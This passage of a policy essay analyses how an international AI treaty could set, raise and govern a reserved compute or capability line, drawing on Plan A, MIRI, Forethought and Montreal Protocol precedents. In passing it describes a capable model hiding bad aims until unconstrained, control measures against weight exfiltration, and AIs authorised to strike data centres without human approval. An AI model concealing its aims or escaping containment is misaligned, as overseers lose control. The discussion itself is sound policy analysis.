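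Intelsat's members were protecting revenue, and if they had admitted a rival too early, they would have lost income that they could measure and make good. Mistakenly raising an AI line could give many developers a dangerous ability at once. The satellite case may still be a warning about motives, because MacAskill's project would share its profits among member states. Those states would lose money whenever outside developers competed with the project, and they could describe that loss as a safety concern. Computer manufacturers' interests pushed the export limit up, sometimes ahead of the evidence, and the owners of an exclusive project would have a similar reason to keep its line low.

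## How far and how fast to raise the line

Computer makers gained from a higher export limit, and Intelsat's owners gained from keeping rivals out. An AI treaty needs a reason for raising its line that does not depend on who profits. The proposals for an exclusive project imply one. The project works above the line until it has shown that some level of capability is safe. What the project has learned then protects the public when less careful developers work at that level. A monopoly on a safe technology wastes its benefits and concentrates power, so states should open the level to everyone.

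### What the project would have to show

Working at a capability level without an accident would not show that the level is safe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that some catastrophic failures may stay hidden, because a very capable model that understands its situation could conceal bad aims until it no longer needs to. He also expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. A project that hurries to stay ahead of its rivals, as MacAskill's would, may get only a few months of experience at each level.

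Whether an exclusive project's safety knowledge carries over to other companies depends on how the project kept itself safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the Plan A scenario, explains that the plan's safety case for AIs as able as top human experts rests mainly on control. The AIs stay in guarded data centres that they could not leave even if they wanted to, with network links so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. An exclusive project that relied on such measures would have shown that its models are safe under those conditions. That result would do little to protect a company running similar models on rented servers, which would benefit much more from a way to make the models themselves trustworthy.

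Opening a level also raises the chance of an accident because more developers work at it. Suppose the project runs a 1% risk of a serious accident each year. If 20 outside developers each run the same risk independently, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18%. Before opening a level, the project would therefore have to show that work there meets a much stricter safety standard than the one it applies to its own work.

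Sharing a safe technology is easier to justify. Kokotajlo thinks a large gap between what the public can use and what a few projects can use is dangerous even if the projects make no technical mistakes.

One objection to MAGIC is that no line could be both safe and acceptable to companies. A line low enough to keep outside development safe would forbid work that companies want to do or already do, which they would resent. If the line were high enough for them to tolerate, the only work left above it would be too dangerous for the exclusive project as well.

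Let a be the highest capability level at which outside developers can work safely, and b the highest at which the project can. The line should be no higher than a, and the project has useful work to do only between a and b. The objection assumes that a and b are close together, which would be true if the danger came mostly from the models themselves and careful handling made little difference. If careful handling does matter, there is room for a project, but stronger containment at the project raises only b. States that want to raise the line should therefore spend much of the project's budget on safety methods that outside developers can copy cheaply. This does not remove the resentment, because companies may already be selling models above a.

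### Holding the line for decades

Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to work safely at the higher levels, so they see no safe range for the project to work in. The halt they propose could last decades. The conditions they say might justify lifting it include a years-long record of solving the technical problems, which would provide evidence that a level is safe; strong controls on misuse, to deal with careless or malicious developers; and a cautious, globally monitored project, which would go first. They give no dates or measurements for these conditions. Researchers would also have to build much of their record on existing models, since nobody could train stronger ones during the halt.

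Alexander gives several reasons against waiting that long. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. Russia suspended participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. States might also hide chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training could eventually move to university-sized clusters that nobody can monitor. A long delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

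These reasons are weaker against the MIRI draft than against a simple freeze. The draft restricts research, which would slow the move to small clusters, and it limits unmonitored chips. It has no comparable safeguard against the treaty collapsing. But if a halt collapsed after 20 years, the world would still have had 20 more years to prepare, provided states had not built up chips in the meantime. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors called a full shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Another person who had worked on the scenario for months preferred a shutdown of more than 25 years, or heavy limits on chip supply.

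### Four rules for timing an increase

States that intend to raise the line could do so on a fixed schedule, wait for a safety case, let outside developers follow the project at a fixed distance, or meet regularly and apply a default if they cannot agree. These rules would have very different effects at the current pace of progress. Task horizons double about every four months, so they become about eight times as long in a year, or about ten times as long at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months.

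Suppose the project's best model has a 50% horizon of 160 hours and the line for outside developers is at 40 hours. The table shows where the line would be a year later.

| Rule | If the project's horizon doubles every four months, to 1,280 hours | If the project pauses at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, line doubles once a year | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Safety case | 40 hours until assessors accept a case | 40 hours until assessors accept a case |
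| Fixed lag of nine months | About 270 hours | 160 hours |
| Yearly review, no change by default | 40 hours until the review | 40 hours until the review |

**Calendar.** If the line rose on fixed dates, companies could plan years ahead, and no government could block an increase to win concessions elsewhere. But the line would rise on schedule even if the project had just found something alarming. A calendar written in FLOP would also depend on a forecast of algorithmic efficiency, as the formula linking pace and efficiency showed. Plan A sets a fixed rate for economic growth rather than for capability, with nations using tradable limits on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. A fixed rate makes more sense for the economy because part of the worry there is the speed of change itself.

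**Safety case.** MAGIC's rule of proving safety before each expansion is of this type. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* develops the idea further, though for regulating American companies rather than an exclusive project. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that a company will cause over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example of a maximum is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group assumes that racing through the most dangerous stretch would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce the risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would indeed have a combined risk of about 42%. For comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic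 failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour.

A risk limit has an advantage over a speed limit because it rewards companies for choosing safer but more expensive methods and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The group admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. An exclusive project would add another conflict of interest, since it would hold most of the evidence for opening a level and would lose income if the level opened. The assessors would need to be independent of the project and able to run their own tests.

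Finishing quickly matters less for a safety case about a fixed capability level than for one about the newest model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and at a four-month doubling time the frontier time horizon grows by more than half over that period. An assessment of the 80-hour level would remain valid until better harnesses let outside developers do more with models of that level.

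**Fixed lag.** Another of the AI Futures Project's options would let American companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A reserved line based on this rule would open to outside developers whatever capability the exclusive project had reached a set time before. If horizons double every T months and the lag is L months, the project's horizon is 2^(L/T) times the longest horizon outside developers may reach. With a nine-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the factor is about 4.8, which would put the starting line in the example at about 34 hours. If progress speeds up, the capability gap widens without any change to the rule.

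A short lag would reserve almost nothing. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that American companies lead Chinese ones by about six months. To keep a nine-month lag, states would have to hold back developers who now catch up in four to six months. This would probably be easier if the leading project guarded its methods.

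The table's last column shows a worse fault, which is that the line would keep rising even if the project stopped because its 160-hour model had behaved dangerously. Outside developers would eventually be allowed to build an equally capable model. A treaty could prevent this by suspending the schedule whenever the project pauses, and by counting months of supervised operation instead of months since training.

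A yearly review would let states use whatever evidence they had, but the frontier could advance eightfold between meetings. Meeting every four months would limit the advance to one doubling, but an investigation as long as METR's would leave states about six weeks to negotiate. The American computer limits went 45 months without a change in the late 1990s, so a treaty should also set a default for missed or deadlocked reviews. A capability line can safely stay where it is by default, but a compute line would need a scheduled cut, because outside developers could otherwise advance as algorithms improve.

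States could combine the rules by reviewing the line regularly with no increase by default, requiring a safety case before any increase, and refusing to consider an increase until the project had worked at the new level for at least nine months. The lag would set the earliest date for a decision but would not raise the line automatically.

### How large each step should be

When states raise a compute line tenfold, the largest newly permitted runs use ten times as much compute as any run that inspectors have seen outside the project. The project may have tested its own models in that range, but outside developers use other data, training methods and safeguards. Inspectors would have to predict how the outside developers' models behave by extrapolating from smaller ones in the monitored band. A threefold step would require much less extrapolation.

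Suppose an unnoticed danger begins at compute level X, and each increase multiplies the line by k. The first increase to reach X will leave the line at X or above, but below k × X. Outside developers could therefore be using almost ten times the compute at which the danger starts before anyone has a chance to see it if steps are tenfold, or almost three times if they are threefold. This limit holds only if states wait long enough after each step for developers to train models in the new range and for inspectors to test them.

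Ho and colleagues' rough 2025 estimates imply that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 0.39 points on their capability scale, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A threefold rise adds about 0.18 points, or a sixth of that distance. If algorithms have improved since the line was last raised, the effective increase is larger than the written one.

Smaller steps need more decisions. Moving from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP takes three tenfold increases or a little over six threefold ones. The American computer limits took between five and eleven months to go from a proposal or the start of a review to a rule. At seven months per decision, tenfold steps would take 21 months and threefold steps about 44. Each decision also allows more lobbying or deadlock, and companies may postpone a large run if they expect the limit to rise soon.

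Smaller steps need not slow the overall pace. Two threefold increases a year permit almost as much growth as one tenfold increase, and states can cancel the second if the first goes badly. Six months is probably close to the shortest useful interval, because a large training run can take three months, a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and some problems appear only once people use the model. If states moved faster, they would have to judge each increase before seeing the effect of the last, as Congress did in 2000.

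For now, steps on a capability scale have to be larger than steps on a compute scale, because capability is measured less precisely. Developers can estimate compute to within about 30%, so inspectors can easily tell a threefold step from no step. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. If states raised a line from 40 to 80 hours, they might not be able to tell whether outside developers had moved into the new range.

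### Plan A's rising ceiling

The most detailed published schedule is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Under Plan A, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train the models under a shared ceiling, and each government regulates its own companies. Although Plan A has no exclusive project, it is useful for designing a reserved line because it sets out a pace for raising a limit that rival states enforce together.

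The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Nearly all chips go to data centres that both can inspect. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo described two types of site to Lawfare. Research and training sites publish all their activity, so that outside scientists can see how companies make each model. Sites that serve customers keep users' conversations private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.

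From the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030, so most of the improvement has to come from more chips. According to the scenario's figures, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the total stock of compute grows roughly fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040.

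The early rate is close to the growth in training compute for the largest models today, so the slowdown comes almost entirely from software. If algorithms now improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If algorithms were held fixed, it would grow fivefold. The comparison is rough because the scenario's figure is for all the world's AI chips and the current one is for single training runs.

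In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at the level of AIs that outperform top human experts, and companies run more and more copies of them. The AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, while other AIs and human monitors watch them. Even with this slowdown, change would feel extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox report economic growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

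The dates are somewhat flexible. If nobody solves alignment, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Alexander says that the jump to superintelligence soon after the handover is there for the sake of the story, and that people should give the aligned AIs until 2100 if they want that long to be sure of their work. The plan follows a rough calendar up to the level of human experts and relies on a safety case beyond it.

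According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He has also changed his mind about the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, but he told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would make a deal more likely.

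### The overhang objection

Plan A stops software progress at the edge of an intelligence explosion but keeps adding chips. This creates an overhang, meaning chips or algorithms that exist but are barred from use and would allow a sudden jump in capability if the restriction ended. Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder.

Davidson's estimate starts from the AI Futures Project's view, as he reports it, that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by x orders of magnitude and each one multiplies the speed by m, the explosion runs m^x times faster. Davidson counts two orders of magnitude by 2033 and two more by 2040, so the explosion would run 5^2 = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5^4 = 625 times faster in 2040, which he rounds to 600. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess for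 m, about 3.

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up if m is 5 | Speed-up if m is 3 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 | 9 | 15 to 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 | 81 | 14 hours to 4.5 days |

The figure for 2040 depends heavily on the growth rate from 2034. If m is 5, the speed-up would be about 240 with growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and about 1,600 with 0.3.

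The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and a consortium of states decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could apply every banned method at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to do this would also grow during the 2030s. Davidson fears that each would be tempted to move first, since a rival's secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

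How much this counts against the plan depends on what would happen without it. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. If the risk is instead about 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected to the arithmetic. Some research takes a fixed amount of time however many chips there are, because people or AIs have to wait for the result of one attempt before making the next. If a tenth of the original year consisted of such waiting, an explosion would take at least 36 days. Doing the rest of the research 25 times faster would bring the total to about 50 days, doing it 625 times faster would bring it to about 37, and waiting another seven years makes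 little difference. Nobody knows the true share, and AI systems might find ways to shorten the waiting. The objection weakens the single-day figure much more than the general worry, since 37 days is still very little time for governments to respond.

### Destroying the new data centres

The AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem. Kokotajlo argues that if the deal fails, states should destroy the data centres built under it, which would roughly restore the position before the deal. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. Kokotajlo regards this as a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could work without it, though at greater risk.

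Davidson doubts that it would work in time. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which point the violator could have copied its weights and algorithms elsewhere and might also have disabled the shutdown devices. A third power would make it harder to decide where to put the data centres. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China and some near the United States, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones near China.

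His greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here the same fear could protect a violator by stopping China from destroying American data centres after a violation. China would also lose by carrying out the threat. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%, but the stored chips that would survive an attack are still split 80% to 8%. Destroying the rest would leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. And because factories and robots could quickly rebuild the data centres, states would have to destroy much of the new economy as well.

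As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would conflict with the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said Trump and Xi accepted in November. A reader of the Forethought newsletter thought good enough verification of compute would solve most of these difficulties. Verification would help with detection, but a government that was certain of a violation could still choose not to destroy its own economy along with its rival's.

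### Letting software advance first

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan. States would ban new AI chips and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. With fewer idle chips, a collapse would be less dangerous and states could pause more easily.

Davidson accepts that putting software first has drawbacks. Adding compute is probably the safer way to make models more capable, because developers can keep using large models that reason in text people can read. Software progress may lead to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can easily interpret. Algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would respond with better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on other people's chips. Someone else could read the newsletter essay's arguments for software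 and still conclude that hardware should come first, and Davidson is unsure which is safer.

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but he leans towards starting with software because states can change course later. If they find that they cannot trust models with unreadable reasoning, they can build more chips, although this takes time. If they start with hardware and then find that destruction would not work, they have to dismantle expensive data centres and factories. He also worries that Plan A would bring China level with the United States in algorithms and closer in chips, so that China might win a race after a collapse.

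The same choice arises with any reserved line in FLOP. Fixing the line and banning new chips would be close to Davidson's alternative, while raising the line with an approved list of methods would be closer to Plan A. If states held the line down but let companies keep buying chips, they would get the overhang without the experience of larger models that Plan A is meant to provide in return. Holding the line for long therefore requires limiting chips too.

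## Who decides each increase

Somebody must accept a safety case for it to take effect, and a regular review needs voting members. The proposed decision-makers are the exclusive project's own board, a council of states, a technical panel, and governments that bargain over each case. All four would depend on evidence from parties with a stake in the decision.

### Who gains and who knows

The exclusive project would benefit from a low line, while outside developers would benefit from a high one, as would governments that tax those developers or want a strong industry. Some states would have both interests. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States would own 52% of the project and also be home to several of the companies the line restricted.

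Each side also knows things that the judges don't. Only the project has worked above the line, so only it knows first-hand what goes wrong there. Outside developers know best what their own models can do, and they benefit from scoring just under the limit. The project could therefore exaggerate the danger, and the developers could understate their models' abilities. Neither side would have to lie, because each chooses which tests to run and which results to send.

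Judges could partly correct for this by giving more weight to evidence that goes against the interests of whoever supplies it. If the project reports that a level is safe for others, it gives up income, so the report is fairly credible. The same is true of a company that reports dangerous behaviour in its own model. The project also has to argue that its own work is safe, or the states may stop it. A treaty could make it submit one file of evidence for deciding both whether it may continue and whether others may enter, so that it could not describe a capability as well understood in the first case and poorly understood in the second. It could still argue that outside developers lack its containment, but it would have to show that its work is safe because of that containment.

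Plan A's open research sites are one remedy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives exposing dangerous practices as one reason for having them. An exclusive project could not be as open, because the reserved line depends on keeping its methods secret. It could show the methods to a small group of cleared inspectors, but they would then know more than the states they advised.

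### Leaving it to the project

In the simplest arrangement, the body that does the research also moves the line. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those from 10^21 up to that limit. States would negotiate to create an agency that enforces the treaty, studies highly powerful AI and adjusts both thresholds. A conference of all member states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, but the articles on these reviews contain no voting rule.

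Under Miotti's draft, the agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence itself. That is the wrong test for raising a reserved line, because an increase depends on what outside developers can do safely.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests a stronger internal check for a project under American law. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as training new models or expanding a system's permissions. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Such a board could restrain a project that took reckless risks, but it would do less to stop one from reserving too much capability for itself, because its members would know the project's work well but outside developers' work hardly at all, and the line would be a side issue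 to them.

### The American share in MacAskill's draft

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought also leaves the figure to the project, but it sets out a voting system based on equity. The United States holds 52%, the eight other founding members share 15%, and 10% goes to countries in good standing. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%, though companies get no votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share, and all others a simple majority.

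The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the project's agreements, but it omits the 10^27 FLOP threshold. According to a note beside the figure, the threshold might vary, and this is up to the organisation. Together, these clauses would let the United States raise or lower the threshold alone, and the other members could not change it against American wishes even if they all agreed.

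The more natural reading of the note is that the organisation can change the figure through its ordinary procedure. The draft could also be read as requiring a treaty amendment, which is a major decision, because the figure appears in the treaty. But the note would then have no purpose, since members can already amend any clause with two-thirds of the votes.

The 10^27 FLOP figure appears again in the clause on non-members, who keep their good standing only if they have not tried to train above it without permission. That clause has no note, so the amendment clause may still apply to it. If the United States cut the members' line to 10^26, then on a strict reading non-members could train with ten times as much compute as members until two-thirds of the votes agreed to change the non-member clause. MacAskill surely didn't intend this, and one sentence linking the two figures would prevent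 it.

The United States might not need to move the line at all, because approval for a single training run above it is also missing from the list of major decisions. An American majority could apparently approve an American company's run, provided overseers verified that the model could not "meaningfully" automate AI R&D. The draft doesn't specify who decides what "meaningfully" means.

Even the two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States, because the draft does not explain how to count equity that carries no votes. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%, which carries no votes, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries none either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The United States would then have 78% of the votes, because only 67% of the equity would vote. If the 10% did vote, the American share would be 67.5%, just over two-thirds.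 If the rule required two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, and only the founders could vote, the United States would need practically every other founder, because the founders together hold 67%.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) must also agree to a major decision, a safeguard the treaty text leaves out. He gives the United States a majority to make the plan feasible and decisions quick, but wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. Adding the threshold to the list and adopting the founders' rule would serve that aim. It would also make the threshold harder to lower when algorithms improve.

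### Councils of states

Scher and colleagues give the decision to an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China. The council needs consensus for anything it does on its own initiative. The technical body proposes new thresholds, and either member can veto them. Other countries may attend some sessions and make nonbinding recommendations for amendments. The council also amends the agreement by consensus and invites all parties to a review conference every three years.

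The commentary on this draft presents consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, but consensus also makes them harder to tighten. Suppose a new method made training three times as efficient, and the head of the technical body used the emergency power to cut the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The cut would need the council's approval to last beyond thirty days. If either Washington or Beijing refused, the limit would return to 10^24, which would now allow three times as much effective compute as before. The draft's ban on research into algorithms would make this situation rarer, but the emergency power exists for cases in which the ban has failed.

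The companion treaty from If Anyone Builds It uses a larger council with no vetoes. Five of the 15 seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to states elected for two years. The council tries for consensus on a threshold change. If it has none after 24 hours, the change needs a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise the line for the whole world. The ten elected members could also outvote all five permanent ones.

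Under this treaty, an exception for a single project is harder to get than a general increase. Letting one medical or self-driving project train above 10^24 FLOP takes at least seven of the ten votes, a two-thirds majority. It would make more sense for exceptions to be easier to get, because inspectors can watch one exempted project closely. Formal amendments are harder still, since a single party can block one, but that gives little protection if the council can change the main limit by ordinary vote.

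In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes an agency that would agree on limits "via discussion with the signatories", after which the limits would become law in each country. He gives no voting rule, but would allow cuts to offset better algorithms and increases only if they are safe. He is less clear about who decides on an increase. Under one appendix the agency can raise the limit, but under another, models above the cap remain forbidden until states agree internationally to lift it.

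| Proposal | Who moves the figure | Votes needed | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | An agency that also does the research | None stated | Not stated |
| Forethought | The project, apparently as an ordinary decision | Majority of vote share | The United States decides |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, subject to the council | Both the United States and China | The figure stays; an emergency change lapses after 30 days |
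| If Anyone Builds It | A council of 15 | Majority of those voting | A vote after 24 hours; a tie rejects the change |
| Keep the Future Human | An agency, after discussion with states | None stated | Not stated |

Apart from Aguirre's, none of these procedures treats raising the line differently from lowering it.

### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project worked out Plan A's rising ceiling in far more detail than who would set it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how the United States and China would monitor each other's chips and destroy them if the deal failed, but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point.

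The plan's main example is a scenario in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the President, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, under the plan, countries would ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation weighted by its bargaining power.

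The critic argues that international agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for instance, is supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without knowing how the two would handle ordinary disputes. The critic also doubts that the omission is an accident, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote. In the discussion below the post, the critic adds that China would object to any body that could outvote it.

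One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited the critic to propose a better institution, and said that open research and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise the rest. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinions of experts who often disagree. A government might also fear that its rival would destroy its data centres for reasons unrelated to AI.

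Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both countries can fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who sets capability thresholds, who keeps the technological lead and how to divide the gains from a slowdown. He thinks the plan treats a shared interest as a bargain that each side would have reason to keep.

The author's claim that a loose deal beats no deal is plausible for a single emergency, when two leaders can settle one question by telephone. It is much weaker for a line that states have to reconsider every few months for a decade or more. Each increase would reopen the whole negotiation, and either side could withhold its consent to win an unrelated concession, such as one on chips.

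A reserved line answers part of the critic's question because it changes what happens when countries disagree. In the scenario, a training method seems to remain legal until enough powerful countries want to ban it, whereas under a reserved line, work above the limit stays prohibited until enough countries agree to allow it. The United States and China could disagree about an increase for a year without either needing to threaten data centres.

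### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), has a tested procedure for changing binding international limits. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they provided two ways to revise it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The timetable for a chemical already on the list can be tightened or relaxed through an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification.

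Article 2 of the protocol requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it with two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Originally, that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which let the biggest users block an adjustment. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this condition, and the two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary formally notifies the parties.

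The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus. The original protocol would have halved the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The London adjustments of 1990 required industrial countries to eliminate them by 2000, and a meeting in Copenhagen two years later moved the date to 1996. In 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes for CFCs, ten years earlier than planned. The rule allowing adjustments by a two-thirds vote probably helped, even though nobody used it, because a lone objector knew that the others could go ahead.

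The procedure also saves time. The adjustments adopted at the London meeting took effect in March 1991. The amendment adopted there, which added further chemicals, needed ratifications and entered into force 17 months later, in August 1992.

For AI, this suggests that the treaty should fix the method of measurement and the list of reserved capabilities, while a faster procedure changes the numbers. Even the faster procedure may be too slow for cuts. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a given amount of compute does the work of 1.7 times as much after the six-month wait, and AI time horizons that double every four months would grow 2.8-fold. Cuts would need to take effect within days, as they would under the emergency power in the MIRI draft, but six months' notice of an increase would do little harm.

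The protocol's parties have also almost always tightened its limits. The main exception, a 2018 adjustment, let countries keep using HCFCs for a few narrow purposes, such as servicing fire-suppression equipment. The parties have never had to decide whether a large banned activity had become safe enough for everyone. They also had help from chemical companies, which developed substitutes and could profit from the switch. An AI treaty would lack this help, because outside developers have no substitute for a more capable model. The procedure is therefore good evidence that states will accept quick, binding cuts to a numerical limit, but weak evidence about increases.

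The double majority might still be useful for increases, depending on how drafters choose the groups. If one group were the states that own the exclusive project, the rule would give a veto to members who profit from a low line. A better second group would be states with neither a share in the project nor a leading AI company, because they would bear the risk of a mistaken increase without much of the gain. Few states would qualify under MacAskill's draft, because even non-members in good standing receive part of the profits. The states that did qualify would also be the members least able to judge the technical evidence themselves.

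### Unequal majorities

A mistaken increase is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal, so states have a reason to require more votes to raise the line than to lower it. To illustrate the drawback of this rule, suppose each of 15 council members judges an increase correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for raising the line | A dangerous increase passes | A safe increase passes |
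|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 votes, one attempt | 21% | 79% |
| 10 of 15 votes, one attempt | 3% | 40% |
| 10 of 15 votes, up to three attempts | 10% | 79% |

On a single vote, the higher majority stops most of the dangerous increases but also rejects most of the safe ones. If the council can vote again at its next two meetings, safe increases pass as often as under the simple majority, and dangerous ones pass half as often. These figures overstate how well voting works, because real members would read the same reports, repeat their earlier votes and follow their interests. But the comparison suggests that a higher majority with frequent meetings is better than a simple majority with rare ones.

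The majority for lowering the line can be smaller, though only up to a point. Let r be the votes needed to raise it, l the votes needed to lower it and n the number of members. To stop two separate groups from undoing each other's decisions, the rule needs

r + l > n

With 15 members and 10 votes needed to raise the line (r = 10), lowering it must take at least 6 votes (l ≥ 6). If five votes were enough, ten members could raise the line in spring and the other five could lower it in summer, and developers would not know which figure to plan for.

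Even with a six-vote requirement, a minority could lower the line year after year, and the project's owners would be the minority most likely to try. Drafters could let the smaller majority lower the line only enough to offset measured improvements in algorithms, which is the purpose Aguirre gives for lowering the limit. If a technical panel found a threefold gain in efficiency, six members could cut a line of 10^27 FLOP to no lower than about 3.3 × 10^26. A deeper cut would need ten votes, because it would take back capability that states had already opened.

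A cut would also have to exempt training runs that inspectors had already approved. Otherwise, six votes could make a company's 90-day run illegal in its last week.

### Separating advice from decision

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a tiered system in which only an international joint laboratory may develop very high-risk AI. Alongside the laboratory, a council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would handle standards and monitoring, and a mechanism would settle disputes. This separates the roles more clearly than Miotti's proposal, in which one agency does the research, enforces the rules and adjusts the line.

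The MIRI draft only partly separates the tasks. The technical body that proposes new figures would not run a competing laboratory, so it would have no commercial interest in them. But the Executive Council appoints the body's head for four years, can renew the term once and can dismiss the head at any time. A head who wants a second term has a reason to avoid bringing the council unwelcome findings. A single longer term would remove that pressure, and so would a rule that the council may dismiss the head only for misconduct.

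The Montreal Protocol separates its expert advisers from the parties, who make the decisions. The parties must assess their controls at least every four years, and must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The panels report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The technical experts include engineers from industry, who have knowledge that governments lack.

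For a reserved line, a technical panel could assess whether outside developers can reproduce the project's safety methods. States should decide how much risk to accept in return for wider access, because that is a political choice. They could agree in advance on the conditions for the next increase. The panel would then report whether developers had met them, and the council could vote only after a favourable report. This would prevent the council from approving an increase on the basis of an industry forecast, as the American government did with computer exports in 2002.

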